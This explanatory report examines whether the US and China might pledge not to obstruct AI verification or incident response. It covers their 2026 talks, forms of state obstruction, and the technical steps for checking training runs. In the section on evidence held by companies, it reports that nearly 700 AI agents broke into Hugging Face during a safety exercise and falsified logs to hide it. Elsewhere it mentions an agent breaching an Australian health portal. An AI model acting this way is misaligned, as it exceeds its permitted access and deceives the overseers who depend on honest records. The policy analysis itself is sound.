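# Pledges by major AI powers not to obstruct verification or incident response

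## What does a state promise when it promises not to obstruct?

A non-obstruction pledge is a state's promise not to block, delay or retaliate against agreed verification or incident response. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it would commit a government that hosts leading AI companies not to interfere with people who check whether states keep the AI rules they have agreed, or with people who investigate and contain a serious accident involving an AI system. The pledge does not by itself limit AI development. It matters most for the United States and China, where most work on the strongest systems takes place. As of late 2026, no major AI power appears to have made such a pledge. The closest equivalent is the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up, which has no means of verification or enforcement (War on the Rocks, 2026).

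### The terms

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, uses "AI" as a catch-all for computational techniques that let machines solve problems that previously only human minds could solve. Frontier AI is a much smaller category that covers only the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, was a frontier system in the spring of 2026, when alarm at its debut led U.S. and Chinese officials to explore an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

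A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four million billion billion, for the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Compute means the chips and processing needed to train and run AI. Running a finished model for its users is called inference, and most chips that do it can also train new models. If a state says it uses its chips only for inference, others will therefore want to test that claim, as the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States explains.

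Verification tests such a claim by gathering and judging evidence of whether a state is keeping a commitment. Inspectors might check what type of chips are in the building, read records of what the chips did, or interview the staff. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the state being examined the Prover and the examiner the Verifier; in many agreements each state is both. No past agreement offered certainty, so verification aims for less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests aiming to make a forbidden training run take a cheating state more than a hundred times as long as it otherwise would.

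States can verify some things without the other side's help by using their own satellites and other remote monitoring tools, which arms controllers call national technical means. Harack and colleagues note that the naval agreements of the early twentieth century could do without cooperative checks because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up. A computation is much easier to hide. Satellite pictures may show a data centre and its power supply, but they do not reliably show what the chips inside are calculating. Checks that could establish this need the Prover's active participation, which gives the Prover many more chances to obstruct.

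An incident-response body receives warnings of serious AI incidents, investigates them or helps contain them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that Australia said an agent (a program that can carry out long tasks by itself) from the American company OpenAI had breached a government health data portal. In a case like this, a response body could take Australia's complaint, ask for the agent's records and help shut the agent off.

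A political commitment is a promise between states that, unlike a treaty, is not meant to bind them under international law. The 2024 understanding in which the United States and China affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons is one example. A state that abandons such an understanding does not break the law by doing so, though it may face other consequences.

### Limits, checks and non-obstruction

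People discussing AI agreements tend to conflate a promise to limit AI development, a promise to accept checks, and a promise not to hinder checks or responders.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains a strict version of the first. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. DeepSeek-R1 lies four times over that ceiling, so the draft would forbid fresh training on a scale that companies have already passed. To make the limit checkable, the draft also has states accept inspectors with continuing physical access to chips, and it bans any concentration larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

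A state can accept a limit without accepting checks. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A state could also accept checks without a limit, for example by reporting its large training runs to a rival but capping none of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that much of the work of checking is the same whatever the rule, because the Verifier has to establish which models, data and code a state used before it can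 test them against anything.

A promise not to hinder checks is harder to distinguish from a promise to accept them. Accepting a check gives someone a right, such as visiting a named data centre twice a year. A non-obstruction pledge concerns the host's conduct around that right, such as whether visas arrive in time, records are intact, and engineers who spoke to the visitors keep their jobs. It also covers people responding to an accident, whose visits can't be scheduled in advance.

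A state can keep a promise not to impede others by doing nothing, so that promise is weaker than a promise to assist. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting the development of superintelligence, and its website includes a draft treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have each party "assist, or not impede" other parties' reasonable measures against such development in states outside the treaty. *Article IX*, on the same website, covers checks on research inside the treaty and would have the parties "assist", with no alternative.

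There is a political reason to keep the promises apart. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials regard any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". A pledge that caps nothing should be easier to sign, though perhaps not by much. An official in Beijing could reply that checks exist to enforce limits, and that foreign inspectors would gather information in the meantime. Scher and colleagues count the leaking of sensitive information among the risks of their proposal.

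### Who would have the right to check?

A promise not to obstruct inspectors is empty unless someone has the authority to inspect. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and the programme was exposed by defectors rather than by the convention's own procedures. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) attributes the failure to a lack of verification and a reliance on self-reporting by states. It contrasts the convention with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which have inspection powers. Since the convention provided no inspectors, the Soviet Union could have kept a promise not to obstruct them while continuing to break the ban.

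For AI, the simplest option is to give the mandate to another state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes reciprocal verification among the things that two governments, typically those of the United States and China, might negotiate. The mandate could also go to a joint commission. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body to coordinate the checks. A third option is an international agency with its own inspectors, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats as a long-term goal. The IAEA had existed for more than a decade before states settled its model inspection agreement in the early 1970s, so a pledge not to obstruct a new agency would have little to protect at first.

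Harack and colleagues also describe an indirect arrangement, much like the one in civil aviation, in which national regulators examine the companies and outsiders examine the regulators. Provers will probably prefer this because it shields their secrets, and Verifiers will like it less because the information is less reliable. It would also allow obstruction to happen domestically, since a government could spoil a check by pressuring its own regulator, without meeting a foreign inspector.

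Mandates for incident response are further off. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They give only a "maybe", after the same five years, to an agreement on detecting and responding to computational emergencies. Washington and Beijing have not settled how large an incident would call for a warning or who would staff the line, and the response office that a pledge of non-obstruction would have to describe does not exist yet.

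### Five kinds of obstruction

States have many ways to frustrate a check or a response. Most of them fall under one of these headings:

1. Refusing access. The host keeps people out of a site, or out of part of it. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to on-site inspection were a stumbling block to arms control agreements. (That was a refusal to agree to inspections, which is different from turning away inspectors after agreeing to them.)
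2. Delaying. The host consents and then takes its time. If visas for an inspection team take three weeks, the operator of a data centre has three weeks in which to wipe its machines.
3. Withholding or falsifying data. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document. This is a European set of confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps, such as notification, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces or technology.
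4. Punishing staff or informants. A government might prosecute an engineer who told inspectors about an undeclared training run.
5. Blocking a body's mandate or budget by vote. A member of a governing council could vote against renewing the inspectors' authority or paying their salaries. In the UN Security Council the permanent five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each do this to a resolution with a veto.

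Refused access is the easiest form of obstruction to recognise, and it is where a pledge could help a Verifier most. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that a state that fails to cooperate has something to hide, and an AI agreement could define refusal as a violation in its own right. The Verifier would then not need to prove that a forbidden training run took place. A slow visa is a weaker basis for an accusation, because the delay may be innocent. Withheld data may leave no trace. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing, and a state does not need to refuse entry to a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Informants then matter a great deal, as they did in the Soviet biological weapons case, so Baker and colleagues outline ways to protect whistleblowers from state suppression.

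Votes raise a different difficulty because they are usually public, and a state that casts one is exercising a right the rules give it. The state can therefore deny having obstructed anything unless the pledge expressly mentions votes.

A state can also refuse some requests without obstructing verification. Unrestrained verification could expose models, code and commercial secrets, so Baker and colleagues want guardrails. Arms controllers use the term "managed access" for inspection under agreed limits that let the host protect secrets unrelated to the check. A host is entitled to enforce those limits, but probably not to add new ones when the inspectors arrive. Without a text agreed in advance, though, inspectors would have little basis for objecting.

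### Evidence in private hands

Much of what an inspector or responder would want belongs to companies, which run data centres, keep the records of training runs, hold the models and employ the people who know what happened. A government can therefore obstruct simply by not compelling its companies to hand over what they have. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both Washington and Beijing would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Until such systems exist, a ministry that receives an urgent question from abroad can truthfully answer that it has no information.

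Records can also be falsified before any official sees them. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to conceal this by falsifying logs. A pledge that forbade only states to tamper with evidence would not have covered this case, because no government had falsified anything. A duty to make companies keep records that their own AI systems cannot alter might have covered it.

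This pushes the pledge from "not impede" towards "assist". A government that took it seriously would have to pass laws or use powers it already has, which makes the promise more politically difficult at home. VOA reports that the current American president has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so even a pledge that doesn't limit the size of training runs may be very difficult politically.

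Whether the pledge's benefits would outweigh that drawback is hard to judge because, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the field has no structured way to evaluate whether proposed AI agreements are enforceable. The answer depends partly on how much access a check on a training run requires and what responders need from a government in the first hours of an incident. It also depends on whether a rival would have a reason to keep the promise when doing so harms its interests, which is harder to determine. The best available evidence is how great powers have behaved when facing comparable choices over satellites, inspectors and the veto. Even a favourable record would not show what holds a state to a promise without legal force, or whether anyone can word the promise so that others notice when a state breaks it.

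## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up an incident channel, a line either government can use to warn or question the other about an AI incident. Their presidents also reached the spoken understanding on military AI that Bessent reported. None of these commitments appears to give anyone the right to enter a data centre, read its records or question its staff.

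### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. His statement, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no date, agenda or participants for the dialogue. A research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai nevertheless judged the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, and said the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue.

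Other Chinese commentators were suspicious. News of the planned talks came out in July, with intellectual property protection and the risks of frontier models at the top of the agenda. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further, which it did in November.

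American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade shortly before the September summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices, where, according to War on the Rocks, American officials proposed a dialogue through which the governments would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Both men are economic officials, so the channel grew out of trade talks rather than contacts between militaries or AI regulators.

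Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September and agreed to both the dialogue and the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthrough, but it cites analysts who said the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### Two texts for one agreement

Each government published its own account of the outcome. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". It also says the two countries agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses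 almost the same wording but replaces "SI" with "AI". It also puts the next exchange "in November 2026", so talks in October would have met only the American terms.

The term "super intelligence" comes from Trump, who says the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House says the two leaders agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list doesn't mention this and uses "AI" throughout. The difference in terms matters little by itself, but having separate texts could cause trouble in a more important dispute, such as one over what counts as an incident, because each government could cite its own version.

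Only the American list, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), includes Trump's advocacy of arms control negotiations among the United States, Russia and China. The Chinese list states that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but neither list sets any kind of deadline for the AI channel.

Beijing also published Xi's remarks from the talks. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, and should work together to prevent its misuse. Taken literally, this leaves little room for inspection, which states want because they guard against each other. But Xi may well have had export controls in mind.

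### Bessent's speech and the chip curbs

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and he repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

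Of these plans, sharing test methods comes closest to verification, because a Verifier would need tests that both sides trust. But it is still far from verification, because a government can explain in detail how it tests its own models without letting foreigners test them.

A few days before the presidents met again, VOA (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the channel was not yet operational and that the governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Such contact may work well while the officials trust each other, but it depends on who holds office, and an incident in the middle of the night would test it.

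Meanwhile, Washington increased the pressure on China. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on AI supply chains, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The next day, three days before Xi received Trump in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Xi had wanted looser restrictions when he came to Washington in September. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new curbs extend to data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence.

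The meeting went ahead anyway, so chip controls and talks about AI incidents can evidently coexist. But the controls give Beijing a reason to withhold facts that verification would require. If China disclosed where its companies train their models, including on rented chips abroad, it might show Washington what to restrict next. This is an inference, and Beijing may not see it this way, but analysts who spoke to CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the controls among the threats to the détente.

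### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The source for the understanding on military AI is Bessent's CNBC interview the next day, and his wording changed during it. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human involved.

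These would be different commitments. If a general launched an operation and an AI system then picked the targets without asking anyone, that would satisfy the last version and violate the first. TechRadar points out that the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough. Until they do, an inspector would not know what to look for.

The Chinese newspaper Global Times reports in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". It has not been established whether the round of the AI dialogue due in November took place. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the round. Nor has it been established that the incident channel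 has started to work since mid-November.

As of early December, Trump and Xi are expected to meet for a fourth time in the middle of the month, when the United States hosts the G20 group of large economies in Miami. The tariff cuts and the trade truce, which they left unfinished in Shenzhen, will probably take up much of the meeting.

### Would obstruction break any of these commitments?

The table applies the five kinds of obstruction to the dialogue and the incident channel, using the published texts.

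| Kind of obstruction | What the texts provide | What a government could do without breaking them |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing access | No site, record or person that the other side may examine | Turn away every foreign investigator |
| Delaying | A month for the next talks, but no time limit for a warning | Report an incident weeks late |
| Withholding or falsifying data | No list of facts to share and no threshold for an alert | Stay silent, or send a misleading account |
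| Punishing staff or informants | No protection for anyone | Prosecute an engineer who alerted the other side |
| Blocking a mandate or budget | No joint body with a mandate or budget to block | Leave its own end of the channel without staff |

A government that skipped the November talks would have visibly violated the texts, but almost any other form of non-cooperation would be compatible with them. The understanding on military AI does not change this, because it covers how armed forces behave and assigns nobody to check.

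The lack of a threshold for alerts matters most, because without one neither government can accuse the other of failing to warn. Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

Specialists who spoke to VOA gave different answers. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's standard, but not Triolo's, a government could in good faith keep quiet about an agent that entered a government database without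 damaging anything.

Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments do not usually announce their own attacks, so in a deliberate case the channel would mostly carry questions and denials. A denial is worth little if the other side can't check it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, could not see how either government would assure the other that it had not deliberately attacked if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. That would take evidence, such as the agents' records or the company's instructions to them, which the September texts don't oblige either government to produce.

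### Resistance to outside control

Some of these gaps may close as officials work out the details, but others reflect what the two governments want. On the day of the September summit, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). VOA reports that in Shenzhen he rejected "anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also called for care and said "we have to watch it".

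Trump's claim that China agrees is weak evidence of Beijing's view, because it suits him to say so. The claim is consistent, though, with the aim in China's latest five-year plan of taking a leading position in science and technology. A government with that aim is unlikely to welcome a slowdown. Xi has also said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control. When reporters asked about the American supply-chain declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive groupings, which suggests that Beijing's attitude to outside checks would depend a good deal on who runs them.

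Neither government signed the declaration on military AI that other states supported in February 2026, although it covered the same subject as the two governments' spoken understanding in November.

Other countries that produce or host AI have also made no pledge against obstructing verification or incident response. Washington's partners in the supply-chain declaration are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to protect sensitive technology, ports, energy supplies and computer networks from outsiders, but did not promise outsiders any access to their AI. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025, is a forum for discussion and has no power to inspect anything.

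### Missing rules at home

The US government can pass on only the information it has, and no federal law requires AI companies in general to report incidents. The accord that the White House reached with leading companies in September 2026 is voluntary.

In China, the difficulty is more that authority is divided. Seven agencies jointly issued the country's 2023 rules on generative AI, including the internet regulator and the ministries responsible for industry and public security. An American official with an urgent question might contact the wrong agency.

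Triolo thinks domestic reporting rules have to come before any agreed threshold for alerts. Technical staff from existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies would run the channel. He also thinks how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Companies will be reluctant to report a weakness to their own government if the details may reach a foreign competitor.

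Until both countries have such rules, each will find it hard to tell whether the other's officials are silent because they are hiding something or because nobody has told them.

### How much more is possible?

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might already be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

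Chan draws a more hopeful conclusion from the American lead, telling The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in it gives him more leeway to approve discussions. The two views are compatible, because a leader who feels comfortably ahead may be willing to talk and still refuse anything that could lose him the lead. Chan himself considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Shenzhen meeting fits McGuire's estimate, since the understanding on military AI did not appear in any of the written statements. But the meeting came only eight weeks after the Washington summit, too soon to show what the limit is.

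War on the Rocks applies a lower standard to the dialogue and the channel, treating them as confidence-building measures, and views them more favourably. Its main precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which the United States used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. In 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

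So even adversaries can expand the uses of a modest communication line over time. But it took 24 years to get from the hotline to the centres, and AI has been developing much faster than that. The later additions also did not give either side a right to inspect the other.

War on the Rocks also makes an argument that applies more directly to obstruction. Once two states share expectations about how they behave, a departure from them can serve as an early warning. If Beijing usually answered American questions within a day and then stopped, Washington would have a warning sign even though no rule required an answer. This works only once both sides have used the channel long enough to know what is normal. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. That risk seems especially high for a dialogue whose only obligation with a set date is to meet again.

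In the week of the Shenzhen summit, US and Chinese military officers met in Shanghai and, according to Global Times, reviewed the past year's implementation of their joint rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. The AI channel has no similar review, but a yearly one would let each government list the times it thought the other had answered late or not at all. It would need no inspectors or access to data centres, so it might be feasible even if McGuire is right.

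Some researchers are working on more ambitious arrangements. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how the two countries could check each other's commitments on AI safety. Its twelve authors, who include Chinese and Western scholars, discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing and contact with public authorities. They do not speak for either government, but their collaboration indicates that scholars in both countries can discuss verification openly.

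One of their tasks is to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check, and the Shenzhen understanding shows how much work this takes. "Humans should always be involved" is too vague to check. If a rule instead required a named officer to approve every strike and the armed forces to keep a record of each approval, a Verifier could ask for those records, though a government could also withhold them.

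## What access does checking a training run require?

To check a training run, a Verifier needs access to chips, records, electricity readings and staff. The host state controls nearly all of these, and satellites cannot replace access to them.

Together, four reports describe in detail the steps for checking a training run, from finding the chips to questioning the people who ran them. Harack and colleagues wrote one at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Baker and colleagues wrote the "six layers" report, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND that had not yet been formally peer reviewed. The other two come from MIRI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* surveys the methods, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues applies them.

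### Finding and declaring the chips

A Verifier first has to know how many AI chips a state has and where they are. The evidence includes manufacturers' sales records, shipping papers and intelligence. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so a Verifier could follow new ones from the factory to the data centre. Chips sold before tracking began are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this count, think further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip may not reveal where it is. Epoch AI identified sites holding 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

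Counting a state's chips shows what it could compute but not what it has computed. The state can block the count by withholding purchase and import records or by keeping inspectors out of its buildings.

The host then declares its data centres, listing each one's owner and the number and type of its chips. Inspectors can't rely on the declaration alone, but they can test it by comparing the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the list and using cameras to see whether chips leave between visits. A host can obstruct by filing the list late or, more harmfully, by leaving a site off it, since most later checks cover only declared chips. A government may object that a list of data centres is also a list of military targets. Baker and colleagues reply that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

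States could also declare individual runs in advance. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require each party to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts, with all the training code and an estimate of the total computation. The treaty's agency could refuse the run if it did not get enough access to the data. The host would therefore have a reason to share information, because it could not lawfully start a run that the agency had refused. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead unless the agency had given notice that it needed longer.

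### Recording what the chips did

For each job, a data centre's operator would log the code, the data, the chips used and the hours they ran. It would also keep checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The log makes "compute accounting" possible. A chip can run at most 24 hours a day, so if confirmed jobs use nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run.

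A log by itself shows only what the operator claims. To let the Verifier check those claims, chips could sign records of their own work, or separate devices could record the data that passes between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, without relying on processors that both sides have to trust. The recordings would be raw evidence of how the operator used the chips, and the Verifier would still have to work out whether that use was allowed.

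A host can stop this step by refusing to let anyone install the devices, or by handing over logs with weeks missing.

### Comparing the records with outside signals

Power meters and network sensors give the Verifier a second source of evidence besides the log. From the log, the Verifier estimates how long the declared jobs should take and how much electricity they should use. Baker and colleagues would treat it as a warning if the jobs seemed needlessly slow, if the chips drew more power than the jobs required, or if the pattern of the readings looked wrong. A Verifier can also convert power use into an approximate FLOP figure, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Software that tries to tell training from other work becomes less accurate when developers spread the training across several providers.

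The comparison shows whether the records are roughly consistent. It works better if the host briefly lets inspectors read a permitted job's code while they measure its power draw. They can then compare later readings with that baseline without seeing any code. The host can prevent this by refusing the meters, withholding the electricity company's records or denying the first look at the code.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers limiting the connections between chips. Operators would arrange chips in pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything else. The slow connections would be good enough for answering users' questions in text but not for training a large model across pods. Inspectors would need to see the cables and install cameras, but they would not need the code. But the limit could also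 prevent permitted work with images or video.

### Re-running a sample

The Verifier can repeat part of a declared job to test whether it took place. The operator supplies the code, the data and a checkpoint from just before the chosen segment. The Verifier runs the segment on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have secured, and checks whether the result approximately matches the next checkpoint.

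The Verifier needs to re-run only a random sample of the training segments. If one segment in twenty is false, and re-running a false segment always exposes it, a sample of 60 gives the Verifier about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In practice re-running is less reliable, and Baker and colleagues want further tests alongside it.

A match is good evidence that the job happened as declared, but it doesn't show whether other jobs are missing from the log. A host can stop the step by withholding checkpoints or data, or delay it for years by not agreeing on where to put the trusted cluster.

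### Settling doubts

A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a broken meter. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier first ask for clarification, then run a focused investigation, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary halt to the chips. Investigators would need to enter the site and talk to staff. Large projects have many potential witnesses. Developers publicly listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini.

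Interviews can reveal contradictions between people's memories and the records, but they cannot prove that nothing happened. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective interviews are, and warn that there may be fewer witnesses as AI systems take over more of the engineering. The host can stop an investigation by refusing visas, closing the building or forbidding employees to speak.

### A worked example

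How much of this access a Verifier needs depends on the size of the run. Take a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and assume the following:

- All the chips are H100s, and each can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format used for training.
- Training uses 40% of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.
- The chips run day and night without breaking down.
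- Using more chips, or more sites, causes no loss of efficiency.
- Each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1 kilowatt. This matches the figure of about 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

Each chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁴ operations therefore takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days. The same arithmetic gives the times for other runs.

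| Size of run | Chip-days | 1,000 chips (1 MW) | 10,000 chips (10 MW) | 100,000 chips (100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 290 | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 116,000 | 116 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 29 million | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

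Chips that are twice as fast would halve these times, and training at 20% of full speed instead of 40% would double them.

Sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach the ceiling. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues want to monitor any group of more than 16 H100s.

A Verifier could do little from outside a site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for sites above 10 MW, where the cooling equipment stands out. In the study they rely on, image-recognition software found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. A company could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month at a 1 MW site, well below 10 MW. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the ceiling in two other proposals they review, would occupy a 100 MW site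 for more than nine months. A lower ceiling covers more models, but it makes the Verifier depend more on the host.

Delaying inspectors is a serious form of obstruction when training runs are short. With 10,000 chips, the 10²⁴ run would take three days, so inspectors who waited three weeks for visas would arrive after it had finished. They could then only examine records, and would have nothing to examine if the operator had not kept any. For runs this short, recording devices or inspectors have to be in place before the run starts.

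A training run is harder to rule out at a larger site because it uses a smaller share of the site's chip-hours. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and the 10²⁴ run would use just under a tenth of them. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would use about 1%, so verifiers would need records and sensors that account for more than 99% of the chip-hours to rule it out. Baker and colleagues expect outside sensors to suit rules that tolerate significant error, so power readings alone would probably not be enough to enforce such a low ceiling at the largest sites.

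### If the work is split across sites

Now suppose the 1,000 chips are split evenly among ten buildings. Given the assumptions above, the run still takes 29 days, 29,000 chip-days and about 700 megawatt-hours of electricity, but each building draws only 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. No inspectorate could visit them all regularly.

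Splitting a training run across distant sites probably slows it down, because connections between sites are slower than those inside a building. Harack and colleagues nevertheless assume that the slowdown will be small, because they want their proposals to work even if training methods improve. Their plans therefore cover small data centres as well as large ones.

If a developer splits training across several sites, the Verifier can add up the chip-hours from all of them, but this works only if the host has declared every site. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and the tracking of chips from the factory to remain useful even when developers divide training among fairly small clusters. Still, each additional site is another place where the host can refuse entry or lose a log. If the sites are in several countries, a pledge by the United States and China alone would not secure access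 to all of them.

### What works now

The four reports differ on how soon states could carry out such checks.

| Report | Usable now | Needs development | Stated confidence and timing | Dependence on the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Satellites and intelligence, for a broad picture | Special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified | Rules on data-centre computation: not verifiable today, verifiable after five years of serious effort | High, since the host must actively show compliance |
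| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Chip registries, visits and counts, all feasible in under a year | Chips that report their location (2–4 years) and secure monitoring processors beside existing chips (1–2 years, plus one for production and fitting) | Verifying many agreements is "likely feasible" even soon, given political will | High for visits, lower once chips can report on themselves |
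| Scher and colleagues | Gathering chips into monitored sites | Their plan does not wait for new technology | "Technically sufficient" if states acted today, though progress in AI could weaken it | Very high, with inspectors having continuing access |
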